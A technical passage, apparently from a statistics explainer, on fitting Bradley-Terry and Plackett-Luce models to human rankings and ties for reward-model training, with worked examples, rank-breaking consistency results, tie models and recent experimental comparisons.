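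In 1957, L. R. Ford gave the exact condition for paired comparisons to have a unique finite solution, and Hunter extended it to rankings. However we divide the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other. An option beats another if it is picked from a set containing both or ranked higher. We can also check the condition by drawing an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison. The condition holds exactly when we can follow the arrows from any option to any other.

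Checking for unbeaten options doesn't catch every case where score gaps grow without limit. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four options, A, B, C and D. A beats B twice and loses once, D beats C twice and loses once, and A beats D in the only other comparison. Every option has won and lost, but neither C nor D has ever beaten A or B. Fitting therefore increases the score gap between the two groups without limit, while the gaps inside each group stay finite.

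If nobody has compared the two groups, the log-likelihood stays flat as the gap between their scores widens, instead of rising forever, so every gap fits equally well. This is normal for responses to different prompts, and the developer can fit each prompt separately.

Analysts sometimes drop the options that cause the problem. Hunter removed four of 87 NASCAR drivers because they had come last in every race they entered. Dropping an unbeaten response would make little sense, since it may well be the best one. Ignoring the problem is no better, because the MM algorithm will keep increasing that response's score towards infinity until its stopping rule ends the calculation, and the result will look like an ordinary large score.

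### Priors, pseudo-comparisons and penalties

A more useful remedy is to add a little information that keeps the scores finite. Newman assumes that, before any data arrive, an option's probability of beating an average option is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This gives a logistic prior on the scores, which has exactly the same effect on the fit as giving every option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a worth of 1. This opponent links all the options, so Ford's condition always holds.

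For the three people who all picked A over B, this prior gives A about an 86% chance of winning the next comparison instead of 100%. The prior matters less as answers accumulate, so after 30 unanimous picks the chance is about 98%.

The strength of the prior can change the order, however. Suppose response X has won both of its comparisons, response Y has won 16 and lost 4, and all their opponents have a known worth of 1. Without a prior, X's worth is infinite and Y's is 4. With one imaginary win and one imaginary loss each, X has a worth of (2 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 3 and Y has (16 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 3.4, so Y comes first. If we halve the imaginary results, X has 2.5/0.5 = 5 and Y has 16.5/4.5 = 3.7, so X comes first. By setting the prior's strength, the developer decides how much to trust a perfect record of two comparisons, and should do so before seeing which response benefits.

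Another approach is to add a small number of imaginary wins, ε, in both directions between every pair of options. Hunter suggested something similar but said its effect on the estimates was unknown. Yan found that it can change the order. In the example with four options, ε = 0.1 gives the order A, B, D, C and ε = 0.5 gives A, D, B, C.

Yan adds imaginary wins only between options that people have compared. The order in the example is then A, B, D, C for every ε, but the sizes of the gaps still depend heavily on ε. A's worth is (1 + ε)/ε times D's, which is 1,001 times for ε = 0.001 and twice for ε = 1. One win can show which option is probably better, but it gives almost no information about how much better. Yan's other tests used two small invented datasets and one American football season, so they don't show that the order will always be stable.

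A penalty works similarly. Before looking for the maximum, the analyst subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the scores, such as a constant times the sum of their squares. That penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) states that the penalty in the PlackettLuce package for R ensures that Ford's condition always holds.

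### Standard errors and uncertain ranks

A finite score can still be very imprecise. The more steeply the log-likelihood falls on either side of its peak, the narrower the range of scores that fit the answers well. To measure the imprecision, the analyst takes the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the peak, reverses its sign and inverts it. The result contains approximate variances and covariances for the scores, and the square roots of the variances are the standard errors.

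In the 9 : 4 : 5 example, the gap between C and B is log(5/4), or 0.22. Under the model, this estimate depends on 50 picks of C and 40 of B, so its standard error is √(1/50 + 1/40), or 0.21. The 95% interval, about −0.19 to 0.64, includes zero, so the true order of C and B could easily be reversed. A's lead over C is 0.59 with a standard error of 0.22, so A's first place is much more certain. If the picks kept splitting 5 to 4, the developer would need about 310 picks between B and C, instead of 90, before the interval excluded zero.

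Standard errors should be given for the gaps between scores, because the zero point is only a convention and standard errors for individual scores can be misleading. In Hunter's table of NASCAR drivers, the score of A. Cameron, who raced once, is set to 0. M. Martin took part in all 36 races but still has a standard error of 1.05, because it includes the uncertainty about Cameron. The standard error of the gap between Martin and another regular driver would probably be much smaller, but to calculate it we would also need the covariance of their scores.

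Hunter adds that these figures aren't estimates of the true standard deviation of a maximum-likelihood score. An option always has some chance of winning or losing every comparison, which would make its score infinite. The usual intervals can still work well in large datasets, but are least reliable for options with few judgements.

Han and Xu show that standard errors fall as people compare an option more often and as each answer ranks more options. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a full ranking of three equally good options carries 1.75 times as much information as a pick of the best one, which cuts the standard errors by about a quarter. This assumes that judges take as much care over second place as over first.

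All these calculations also assume that the model is right and that the answers are independent. In the worked example, people's preference between B and C depended on whether A was also an option, so the standard error of 0.21 leaves out the largest source of doubt. More answers would reduce the standard error, but the order of B and C would still depend on the mix of three-way and two-way questions.

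## Splitting rankings into pairs or using them whole

The Plackett–Luce likelihood can use a ranking whole, but most code for training reward models takes pairs of one chosen and one rejected response. A developer with rankings must therefore either change the training loss or split the rankings. *Rank-breaking* means splitting rankings or choices into pairs and fitting the pairs as if they were independent. The ranking A, B, C becomes A over B, A over C and B over C, and the Bradley–Terry formula handles each pair separately.

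Splitting rankings into pairs wrongly treats pairs from the same ranking as independent. If the model is right, the method can still be a *consistent estimator*, meaning its estimates approach the true values as the data grow, but this depends on which pairs the developer keeps.

### Which pairs to keep

Suppose 105 judges rank the three explanations of inflation, A, B and C, which have worths of 4, 2 and 1. Each ranking appears exactly as often as the Plackett–Luce model predicts, so the most common order, A, B, C, comes from 40 judges and the least common, C, B, A, from 5. The table shows the wins under four ways of splitting these rankings. The last column gives the worths from a Bradley–Terry fit, with C's worth set to 1.

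| Pairs kept | A against B | A against C | B against C | Fitted worths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70 : 35 | 84 : 21 | 70 : 35 | 4, 2, 1 |
| First place against the rest | 60 : 30 | 60 : 15 | 30 : 15 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Neighbours only | 50 : 29 | 44 : 16 | 46 : 25 | 2.9, 1.8, 1 |
| Top against bottom only | 20 : 6 | 40 : 5 | 24 : 10 | 8, 2.4, 1 |

Using all pairs gives the right odds of 2, 4 and 2, and so does comparing only first place with the rest. Keeping only neighbouring pairs shrinks the differences between scores, and keeping only the top-bottom pair stretches them. More judges would not correct these errors, because the counts already match the model exactly.

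Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, proved that rank-breaking is consistent for Plackett–Luce data if and only if, for each place k, all comparisons between the option in that place and the options below it have the same weight. The weight can differ from one k to the next and can be zero. Keeping only the comparisons of first place against the rest satisfies this condition, with a weight of 1 for k = 1 and 0 for every other place. Keeping only comparisons between neighbours violates it, because first place is compared with second but not with third.

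While A and B are both still available, Luce's rule makes a judge pick A twice as often as B, and whichever option the judge picks beats everything left. A therefore beats B twice as often as B beats A, as long as the developer keeps or drops all the wins from each pick together. Dropping wins according to where the loser finished biases these odds. When A comes first, B comes last a third of the time, so a third of those wins over B stay in the top-against-bottom data. When B comes first, A comes last only a fifth of the time. The odds rise from 2 to 2 × (1/3)/(1/5), or about 3.3, which is the 20 to 6 in the table. Keeping only neighbours in the ranking biases the odds the other way, because a strong loser tends to finish just behind the winner.

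Comparing predicted and actual wins doesn't reveal the mistake when the pairs are top against bottom. The worths 8, 2.4 and 1 reproduce the three sets of odds exactly, and the same happens for any three worths. Each fitted worth is proportional to the odds that the option comes first, which are 60 to 45 for A, 30 to 75 for B and 15 to 90 for C. The model still predicts that A beats C eight times in nine instead of four times in five.

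All four methods put A, B and C in the right order, but errors in the order can appear when some options' scores come from split rankings and others' don't. Suppose another response, E, has a worth of 6, and judges have only compared it with C, one pair at a time. Those comparisons correctly give E six times C's worth. If A's score comes from top-against-bottom pairs, A gets eight times C's worth and finishes above E, although E is better.

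Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that many academic studies on training language models make this selection by generating several responses to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model and keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring. The figures above don't directly apply to a reward model that gives a response the same score every time, because it doesn't make Plackett–Luce errors. The figures do apply if the developer takes the top and bottom of human rankings and treats the margins as meaningful.

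Zhao and Xia's full theorem also allows a separate weight for each pair of options. The weights must link all the options, and the weight for A against B must be the same whichever won. A developer may therefore give more weight to closely matched responses, but may not give less weight to surprising results.

The condition on places is specific to the Gumbel noise behind Luce's rule. If the noise is normal, as in Thurstone's model, Zhao and Xia show that the only consistent selection is all pairs with equal weight. All pairs work because a judge in a random-utility model adds noise to each option's value once and sorts the options by the totals. Option A therefore ranks above option B as often as it would win a direct comparison, whatever shape the noise has.

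### When judges don't follow the model

Consistency is guaranteed only for data that the model could have produced. Suppose instead that 50 judges rank the responses A, B, C and another 50 rank them C, B, A, perhaps because half prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. The two methods then place B differently, even though they use the same 100 rankings.

| Method | Worth of B, if A and C have 1 | Place of B |
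|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | Level with A and C |
| Whole rankings, Plackett–Luce | 1.41 | First |
| Whole rankings, worst option removed first | 0.71 | Last |
| First place against the rest | 0 | Last |
| Top against bottom only | None | No score |

Suppose half the judges rank three options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If the rankings are split into all their pairs, every contest ends 50 to 50, so Bradley–Terry rates the three options equally. The Plackett–Luce model, fitted to the whole rankings, puts B first, with a worth of √2 against 1 for A and C. This is because it treats each ranking as a series of picks from the top down. A and C each win half of the first picks but lose all of their second picks, while B wins every second pick. If the model instead has judges build the ranking from the bottom up, the same argument puts B last.

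All of these answers are calculated correctly. They differ because the Plackett–Luce model can't produce a population split like this, so there are no true worths for the methods to converge on, and each method summarizes the disagreement differently.

### Answers that leave part of the order open

Splitting is riskier when judges give less than a full ranking, as they often do. Suppose the 105 judges say only which response is worst, and 64 name C, 30 name B and 11 name A. Naming C implies that A beats C and that B beats C. If we enter both pairs for each judge, A's odds of beating C come out at 64 to 11, or 5.8, when the true figure is 4. The fitted worths of A, B and C are 5.8, 2.1 and 1. As before, the error arises because a pair enters the data only when its loser finishes in a particular place, in this case last.

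Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give a remedy for such *partial orders*, answers that rank some pairs of options but not others. They look for *separators*, options that have at least one option ranked below them and every other option ranked above or below them. The developer then keeps only the pairs in which a separator beats an option below it.

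In one example with six options, the judge puts A first, B above C, D somewhere between A and E, C above E, and E above F. This answer implies 13 pairwise relations. Only A and E are separators, so the developer keeps A's five wins and E's win over F, and discards the other seven relations even though the judge expressed them.

The remedy can discard much of the data from formats a developer might use. In best–worst scaling with four options, only the best option is a separator, so the remedy keeps three of the five relations. It keeps none when judges name only the worst option, or the top two without an order, because these formats have no separator. When judges name the top few in order, each named option is a separator, so no relations are lost.

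The alternative is to compute the exact likelihood by adding the probabilities of all rankings consistent with the answer. A best–worst answer about four responses leaves only two such rankings, so there is little reason to split it. The sum becomes impractical in large sets. If a judge names the tenth-place option and the nine above it without ordering those nine, they can be arranged in 9!, or 362,880, ways. Khetan and Oh estimate that rank-breaking avoids this sum but increases the error by a factor of about ten, the position of the named option, ignoring logarithmic terms.

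Their method also assumes that the developer fixes the form of the answer in advance and the judge only fills in the names, so it doesn't cover judges who decide how many options to rank.

### Weighting the pairs

Even a consistent split can waste information by giving the picks the wrong weights. Suppose a judge picks the best of r options and the current scores are all equal. If the answer is treated as one pick under Luce's rule, the log-likelihood has a slope of (r − 1)/r in the winner's score and −1/r in each loser's. If it is split into r − 1 pairs, the slopes are (r − 1)/2 and −1/2, which are r/2 times as large. At equal scores, splitting a ranking of four into all pairs therefore gives the first pick a weight of 2, the second 1.5 and the last 1.

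Khetan and Oh correct for this by dividing each pair's weight by the number of options below the separator. With four options, each of the three pairs from the first pick then has a weight of 1/3, each of the two from the second pick has 1/2, and the last pair has 1. They tested these weights in simulations with 1,024 options, showing each simulated judge 128 of them. When judges ranked the top few in order, the weighted split was as accurate as maximum likelihood, and both were more accurate than equally weighted pairs.

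In another simulation, judges revealed the options in eight randomly chosen places in their rankings. The error of the weighted split kept falling as the number of judges grew. Using an equal number of randomly chosen pairs, all with the same weight, gave an inconsistent estimator. With few judges, however, the inconsistent method can have the smaller error because its estimates vary less. A developer with little data may therefore be better off with a slightly biased method, but it is hard to know in advance when.

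### How much accuracy splitting costs

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches for reward models. One estimator maximises the Plackett–Luce likelihood of whole rankings of K responses, and the other splits each ranking into all its pairs. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, as if training adjusted only the last layer of a network. Under this assumption, both estimators converge on the true reward, and the whole-ranking estimator has the smaller variance with enough data.

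Their simulations used between 10 and 500 rankings at a time, each of four or nine responses, with rewards based on three random features. As the data grew, the estimator that used whole rankings had a smaller error than the one that split them into pairs, and the gap was larger with nine responses than with four. Their finite-sample guarantee looks better for the pairwise estimator, but they attribute this to a loose proof for whole rankings.

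If each option has its own score, rather than one computed by a network, we can calculate the gap when the options are equally good. The error variance of the difference between two scores is then proportional to 4(K + 1)/(3K) when we use all pairs and to (K − 1)/(K − H) when we use whole rankings, where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. Treating the pairs as independent would give 4/K on the same scale.

| Options ranked | Pairs | Extra rankings needed with all pairs | True standard error, compared with one that treats the pairs as independent |
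|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4% | 1.15 times |
| 4 | 6 | 6% | 1.29 times |
| 9 | 36 | 14% | 1.83 times |

The loss of accuracy is modest, at least for equally good options. The last column is more worrying, because software that treats the 36 pairs from each ranking as separate judgements reports standard errors little more than half their proper size. Zhao and Xia give the correct formula, which measures how much the slopes vary from one whole ranking to the next. Resampling whole rankings instead of pairs gives much the same result.

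Splitting can also save computing time. Zhao and Xia simulated full rankings of ten options 50,000 times. With many rankings, two rounds of Maystre and Grossglauser's algorithm gave the most accurate scores and took the longest. Khetan and Oh's split was the fastest and least accurate. A second pass that gave more weight to options with similar scores fell between them in both speed and accuracy. The saving matters mostly for leaderboards, because with a reward model, running the network on the responses usually takes far longer than any of this arithmetic.

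### Does a longer ranking really contain more answers?

The case for using whole rankings depends on the Plackett–Luce model correctly describing how the parts of a ranking relate to one another. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, point out an implausible consequence of the model, which is that comparisons within one ranking are independent as long as no option appears in two of them. A ranking of ten options therefore contains five independent comparisons, so in their theory a developer needs to ask correspondingly fewer questions.

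Suppose the ten options are five copies of A and five copies of B. The developer can match each copy of A with a copy of B and read five independent comparisons of A with B from one judge's ranking. If A has twice B's worth, the Plackett–Luce (PL) model gives a (2/3)⁵, or 13%, chance that A wins all five. A real judge who prefers A would put every copy of A above every copy of B. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefits of larger K "might be an artifact of the PL model", since a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently.

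Developers ask judges to rank exact copies only as an attention check, but nine responses sampled from one language model will often include several that make the same points in the same order. A judge's opinion of those points then affects many pairs, and the fit counts it many times whether it uses the whole ranking or all the pairs. The objection therefore applies more to collecting long rankings instead of separate pairs than to how to fit a ranking already collected.

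Long rankings are also hard for people to make. Zhu and colleagues therefore restrict their analysis to small K and cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options.

### Rankings in reward-model training

Reward-model developers have used both approaches. Ziegler and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019, asked people to pick the best of four responses and didn't split the answer. If y⁺ is the chosen response, their loss was

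loss = −log [ exp(r(x, y⁺)) / sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all four responses ]

Machine-learning researchers call this a softmax loss. It is also the negative log-likelihood of a pick under Luce's rule. Tang and Feng derive a similar loss for language models from the economics of discrete choice.

To train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had people rank four to nine responses to each prompt. They split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. When they shuffled the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the network on that response eight times.

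They kept all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element and averaged the losses. The network then scores each of nine responses once, instead of running 72 times for 36 separate pairs, and one update uses all the results. Averaging also gives a ranking of nine no more total weight than a ranking of four. That is a reasonable precaution if one judge's 36 pairwise preferences mostly reflect one opinion, though it wastes information if the Plackett–Luce model holds.

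Zhu and colleagues' analysis supports splitting rankings into pairs as a consistent method, but suggests that the whole-ranking loss would use the same data better. Starling, an openly available reward model from 2023, was trained with the whole-ranking loss.

DPO extends to rankings as easily. The part of its reward that depends only on the prompt multiplies the worth of every response by the same factor, so it cancels in Luce's rule for a set of any size, as it does for a pair. If a judge ranks the top two of five responses, the loss is the sum of two softmax losses, one over all five and one over the four left after the first pick.

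### Recent tests

Tang and Feng tested this kind of training on language models. They generated several responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and used an existing reward model to judge them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different losses and measured how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses. In one comparison, they kept the labels fixed. They took the top two of five responses, in order, and either split this ranking into pairs for DPO or used it whole.

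They also tried a loss from a *Mallows model*, in which only the order of the options matters. The better of two options wins with a fixed probability, however much better it is. In a larger set, an option's chance of being chosen falls by a constant factor with each step down the true order.

| Loss and labels | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
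|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairwise labels | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, top two split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Luce's rule, best only | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Luce's rule, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, pairwise labels | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

With the same top-two labels, the whole-answer loss from Luce's rule beat the split by 6 to 12 percentage points on every measure, a far larger gap than the theory of consistent estimators would lead one to expect. The split even did worse than ordinary DPO, which had less information. One possible explanation is overfitting of the kind Ouyang and colleagues found, since the top two of five give seven pairs per prompt. The result may therefore depend as much on how the pairs were used in training as on the splitting itself.

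Other rows give less support to richer labels. Adding second place to Luce's rule made almost no difference. The Mallows loss with only pairwise labels did better than Luce's rule with the top two on three of the four measures, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the detail in the labels. Luce's rule with the top two also falls slightly behind ordinary DPO once AlpacaEval adjusts for response length, so part of its lead in the raw win rate probably comes from longer answers.

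Tang and Feng also varied how many top places the Mallows loss used from each ranking of five responses. The AlpacaEval win rate was 51.2% with the best response only, 53.0% with the top two, 52.6% with the top three and 51.1% with the top four, which is equivalent to a full ranking. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so these results are compatible with no difference and give no reason to make judges rank the responses at the bottom of the list.

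The labels came from a reward model, so they don't include the mistakes a tired or careless person might make when choosing fourth place. The direct comparison of split and whole answers covers only one base model. On two other models, Gemma-2-9B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct, Tang and Feng compared the Mallows top-two loss with DPO on pairwise labels. The Mallows loss had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, by 4 points for Gemma and 18 for Mistral, but DPO was ahead for Gemma after adjusting for length.

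A robotics experiment compares the two methods more evenly. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on manipulation tasks such as opening a drawer. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked sets of three, four or five pictures of the arm by how far the task had progressed. One reward model learned from the whole rankings and another from all the pairs in those rankings. Both used the same ranking sizes, the same number of questions and the same random method of choosing pictures.

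The best whole-ranking set-up completed its task in 86% of attempts on average. In each of the three tasks, at least one of the three ranking sizes matched or beat the other methods. This is a weak test because it gives the whole-ranking method three chances to succeed. Katkuri and colleagues also report that, in two of the three tasks, either the whole-ranking or the all-pairs method had the highest success rate of the preference-based methods. This suggests that asking for rankings was useful, but it doesn't show which way of fitting them is better.

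Lee, Yi and Oh found that longer rankings can improve learning in theory if the developer chooses informative sets of options, but in their experiments a method that split the rankings into pairs ran faster and performed better. Xu and Kankanhalli proved that under both Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce, when preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some preferences can cause large changes in others, though Plackett–Luce is less sensitive.

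### Choosing a method

If the developer can change the training code, the whole-ranking loss is a sensible default when judges name the best response or the top few in order. It gives each pick its proper weight under the model and assumes no order among the responses the judge left unranked. It also avoids the repeated updates that caused overfitting at OpenAI. The main practical drawback is that all the responses in a ranking have to fit into memory together.

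Splitting a ranking into all its pairs is a good second choice, and for full rankings it loses little accuracy. It works with existing pairwise code and doesn't assume that judges rank from the top down. It is also more robust if the noise isn't Gumbel. The pairs from one prompt should stay together in training, and any standard errors should be calculated with the whole ranking counted as one answer. If the judge named only the top few responses, the developer can still use every pair in which a named response beats one below it.

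Keeping only the top and bottom responses is harder to justify when the data come from human rankings. It gives pairs with a clear winner, which may reduce labelling errors, and it does little harm if the developer needs only a rough order. But it exaggerates the reward margins by different amounts for different pairs, so rescaling the rewards afterwards can't correct the margins. In the worked example, the gap between A and B grows by 74% and the gap between B and C by 26%.

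When a set of options has many full rankings, fitting the scores both ways is a useful check on the Plackett–Luce model. If the judges follow the model, whole rankings and all pairs lead to the same scores as data accumulate. A difference too large to be chance therefore means that they don't follow it, as in the example where B came first under one method and level under the other.

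## Handling ties between two options

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison has a winner, so it cannot represent ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes, of which 20.4% were ties. A developer can either remove ties before fitting the model or use a model that assigns them a probability.

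This choice can change the order of the options. Suppose A, B and C are now three versions of the chat assistant, and judges compare A with C on 100 prompts and B with C on another 100.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| B against C | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Nobody has compared A with B, so their order depends on how far each is ahead of C. We can set C's score to 0.

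### Discarding ties, tossing a coin and counting half-wins

The simplest rule is to discard the ties and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the rest. A then has odds of 30 to 10 against C, which gives a score of log 3, or 1.10. B has odds of 70 to 30 and a score of 0.85, so A comes first. Developers often discard ties in AI training. For example, Llama 3's developers dropped pairs of similar responses before training with DPO (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*).

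Another rule is to toss a coin for each tie. On average, A gets 30 of the 60 ties and finishes with 60 wins and 40 losses, for a score of log 1.5, or 0.41, which puts it behind B. But in about three of every thousand runs, A would get more than 40 of the ties and finish above B.

The *half-win rule* counts each tie as half a win for each side, which gives the coin's average result without the randomness. A then has 60 wins and 40 losses, and B leads with a score of 0.85 to A's 0.41. According to Ameli and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues used this rule for Chatbot Arena. A variant counts each tie as a full win for both sides, which gives A 90 wins and 70 losses and lowers its score to 0.25.

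These rules differ in the share of the 60 tied judgements they effectively give A. If the judges had been forced to choose, A would have needed 40 of the 60, or two thirds, to match B's 70 wins. The half-win rule gives A half. Discarding the ties amounts to giving A three quarters, because it assumes they would have split in the same 30 to 10 ratio as the other judgements.

When workers are unsure, their answers may be better than guesses but less accurate than their definite answers. In Jenadeleh and colleagues' dot-counting experiment, about 73% of workers' definite answers were right, compared with about 65% of the extra answers they gave when they had no "not sure" button. But workers were presumably unsure mostly about the hardest pairs, so the two percentages don't cover the same questions.

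With only 100 judgements per pair, neither order is certain. Discarding ties puts A ahead by 0.25 with a standard error of 0.43, and the half-win rule puts B ahead by 0.44 with a standard error of 0.25. If the developer collected twenty times as many judgements and they split in the same way, the two rules would still favour different options, and both 95% intervals would exclude zero.

The half-win rule also needs its own standard errors. Ordinary software treats the totals as 60 whole wins and 40 whole losses, as if a coin toss had settled each tie, and reports a standard error of 0.20 for A's score. The correct figure is about 0.125, because a tie always adds exactly half a win and so contributes less variation than a coin toss would.

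### The Rao–Kupper model

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper objected in 1967 that a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers. They reasoned that a judge can't notice a very small difference, so they added a threshold to the Bradley–Terry model.

Their model is easiest to follow in terms of scores with Gumbel noise. A no longer wins whenever its total is higher, but only if it is higher by more than a threshold η. C wins only if its total is higher by more than η, and otherwise the judge calls a tie. The difference between two Gumbel disturbances is below any value z with probability σ(z), so the probability that A wins is σ(s(A) − s(C) − η). In terms of worths, with θ = exp(η),

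P(A beats C) = w(A) / (w(A) + θ w(C))

P(C beats A) = w(C) / (w(C) + θ w(A))

Subtracting both from 1 leaves

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) w(A) w(C) / [(w(A) + θ w(C)) × (w(C) + θ w(A))]

When the threshold is zero, θ is 1, ties have probability zero, and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Two equally good options tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is one third when θ is 2.

The model doesn't preserve Luce's odds, which equal the ratio of the two options' worths. Suppose A has twice C's worth and θ is 2. A then wins 50% of comparisons, C wins 20% and 30% are ties, so the odds among comparisons with a winner are 2.5 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. Without the threshold, A would win two thirds of comparisons and C one third. The threshold turns a quarter of A's wins into ties but two fifths of C's, because the weaker option's wins are more often narrow.

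### The Davidson model

In 1970, R. R. Davidson started from two properties he wanted the probabilities to have. The first was Luce's: the chances that A wins and that C wins should be in the ratio of their worths, so that they equal k w(A) and k w(C) for some number k. The second was that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of those two chances. Calling the constant of proportionality δ, the tie probability is k δ √(w(A) w(C)). The three probabilities must add up to 1, which determines k and gives

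P(A beats C) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(C) + δ √(w(A) w(C))]

P(tie) = δ √(w(A) w(C)) / [w(A) + w(C) + δ √(w(A) w(C))]

Here δ is the tie parameter, and setting it to zero gives the Bradley–Terry model. Firth and colleagues point out that two equally good options tie with probability δ/(2 + δ) and that, leaving out ties, A beats C with probability w(A)/(w(A) + w(C)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. Chen and colleagues write 2ν instead of δ, so their tie parameter ν is half as large for the same data.

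In the Rao–Kupper model, the tie probability is proportional to the product of the two win probabilities. This product falls faster than their geometric mean as the gap in strength between the options grows. The table compares the models at θ = 2 and δ = 1, where equally good options tie a third of the time. Each cell gives the percentages for A winning, a tie and C winning.

| Worth of A, if C has 1 | Rao–Kupper | Odds without ties | Davidson | Odds without ties |
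|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 1 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 / 30 / 20 | 2.5 | 45 / 32 / 23 | 2 |
| 4 | 67 / 22 / 11 | 6 | 57 / 29 / 14 | 4 |
| 16 | 89 / 8 / 3 | 29 | 76 / 19 / 5 | 16 |

If the Davidson model is right, discarding ties still gives consistent estimates of the scores, because the remaining answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same worths. It also loses little information. When two options are equally good and the tie parameter δ is known, a tie adds nothing to the precision of the estimated gap between them. When the options are unequal, a tie is evidence that the gap is small. With δ = 1, discarding ties loses about 4% of the information when one option has twice the other's worth and 14% when it has four times.

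The half-win rule, by contrast, shrinks the gaps between scores. In the Davidson columns of the table, an option with four times the worth of its rival wins 57% of the time and ties 29% of the time, which gives it about 71% of the points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that share corresponds to odds of 2.5 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. When δ is 2, so that equally good options tie half the time, the rule exactly halves every gap. Shrinking every gap by the same factor wouldn't change the order, but in the example all the ties fall on one pair, so the gaps don't shrink equally.

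### The example under both models

When analysts fit the Davidson model by maximum likelihood, each option's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties must equal the actual figure, and the predicted total of ties must equal the actual total. Counting a win as one point and a tie as half a point, A has 60 points against C and B has 70. If both pairs share a tie parameter, whatever its value, expected points rise with the score, so B must finish first. Firth and colleagues note a similar result for tournaments in which every option meets every other equally often, where the Davidson order always matches a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. A developer who fits one shared tie parameter to such data therefore gets the same order as from counting each tie as half a win.

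The fit gives a δ of about 0.96 (0.48 in Chen and colleagues' notation), with scores of 0.60 for A and 1.26 for B. It matches the data very badly. It predicts 31.5 ties between A and C and 28.5 between B and C, but there were actually 60 and 0. If the shared parameter were right, a mismatch this large would practically never happen (chi-squared 84, one degree of freedom). With 28.5 ties, B can reach its 70 points only with about 56 wins and 16 losses, so B's predicted odds of beating C are 3.5 to 1, compared with the judges' actual odds of 2.3 to 1.

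Giving each pair its own tie parameter fixes the fit and puts A ahead again. The parameter is 3.46 for A against C and zero for B against C, and the scores return to 1.10 for A and 0.85 for B, the same as when we discard the ties. Each pair's parameter accounts for that pair's ties, so only the other answers determine the scores.

Giving each pair its own threshold in the Rao–Kupper model doesn't have this effect. A then scores 0.67 and B scores 0.85, so B stays ahead.

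| Method | Score of A | Score of B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard ties | 1.10 | 0.85 | A |
| Half-win rule | 0.41 | 0.85 | B |
| Full win for both sides | 0.25 | 0.85 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, one threshold | 0.38 | 1.23 | B |
| Davidson, one tie parameter | 0.60 | 1.26 | B |
| Rao–Kupper, separate thresholds | 0.67 | 0.85 | B |
| Davidson, separate tie parameters | 1.10 | 0.85 | A |

With separate parameters, the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models both reproduce all six counts exactly, so we can't use measures of fit to choose between them. They differ in how they predict the 60 tied judgements would have split in a forced choice, which the data don't show. The Davidson model predicts that 75% would have gone to A, and the Rao–Kupper model predicts about 60%. The break-even share is two thirds.

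The order therefore depends on why the judges declared ties. If they tied A with C because the two assistants are nearly equal, the 60 ties are evidence that A is only slightly better than C, and B should come first. If they tied them because 60 of the prompts were so easy that any assistant would have answered well, the ties are not evidence about A, and A should come first because it beat C on 30 of the other 40 prompts.

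### Do ties on Chatbot Arena mean that models are close?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties depend more on the question than on how closely matched the models are. The paper uses three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 on text models, 24,000 on search assistants and 30,000 on models that read images. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each set.

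Tang and colleagues first tested four rating systems, including Elo, which comes from chess, and a version of the Bradley–Terry model that updates scores after every vote. Each system processed the votes in order and predicted each result, including draws, before using it to update the scores. A system predicted a draw when the two models' chances of winning were close enough. Tang and colleagues then ran the systems again without updating the scores after draws.

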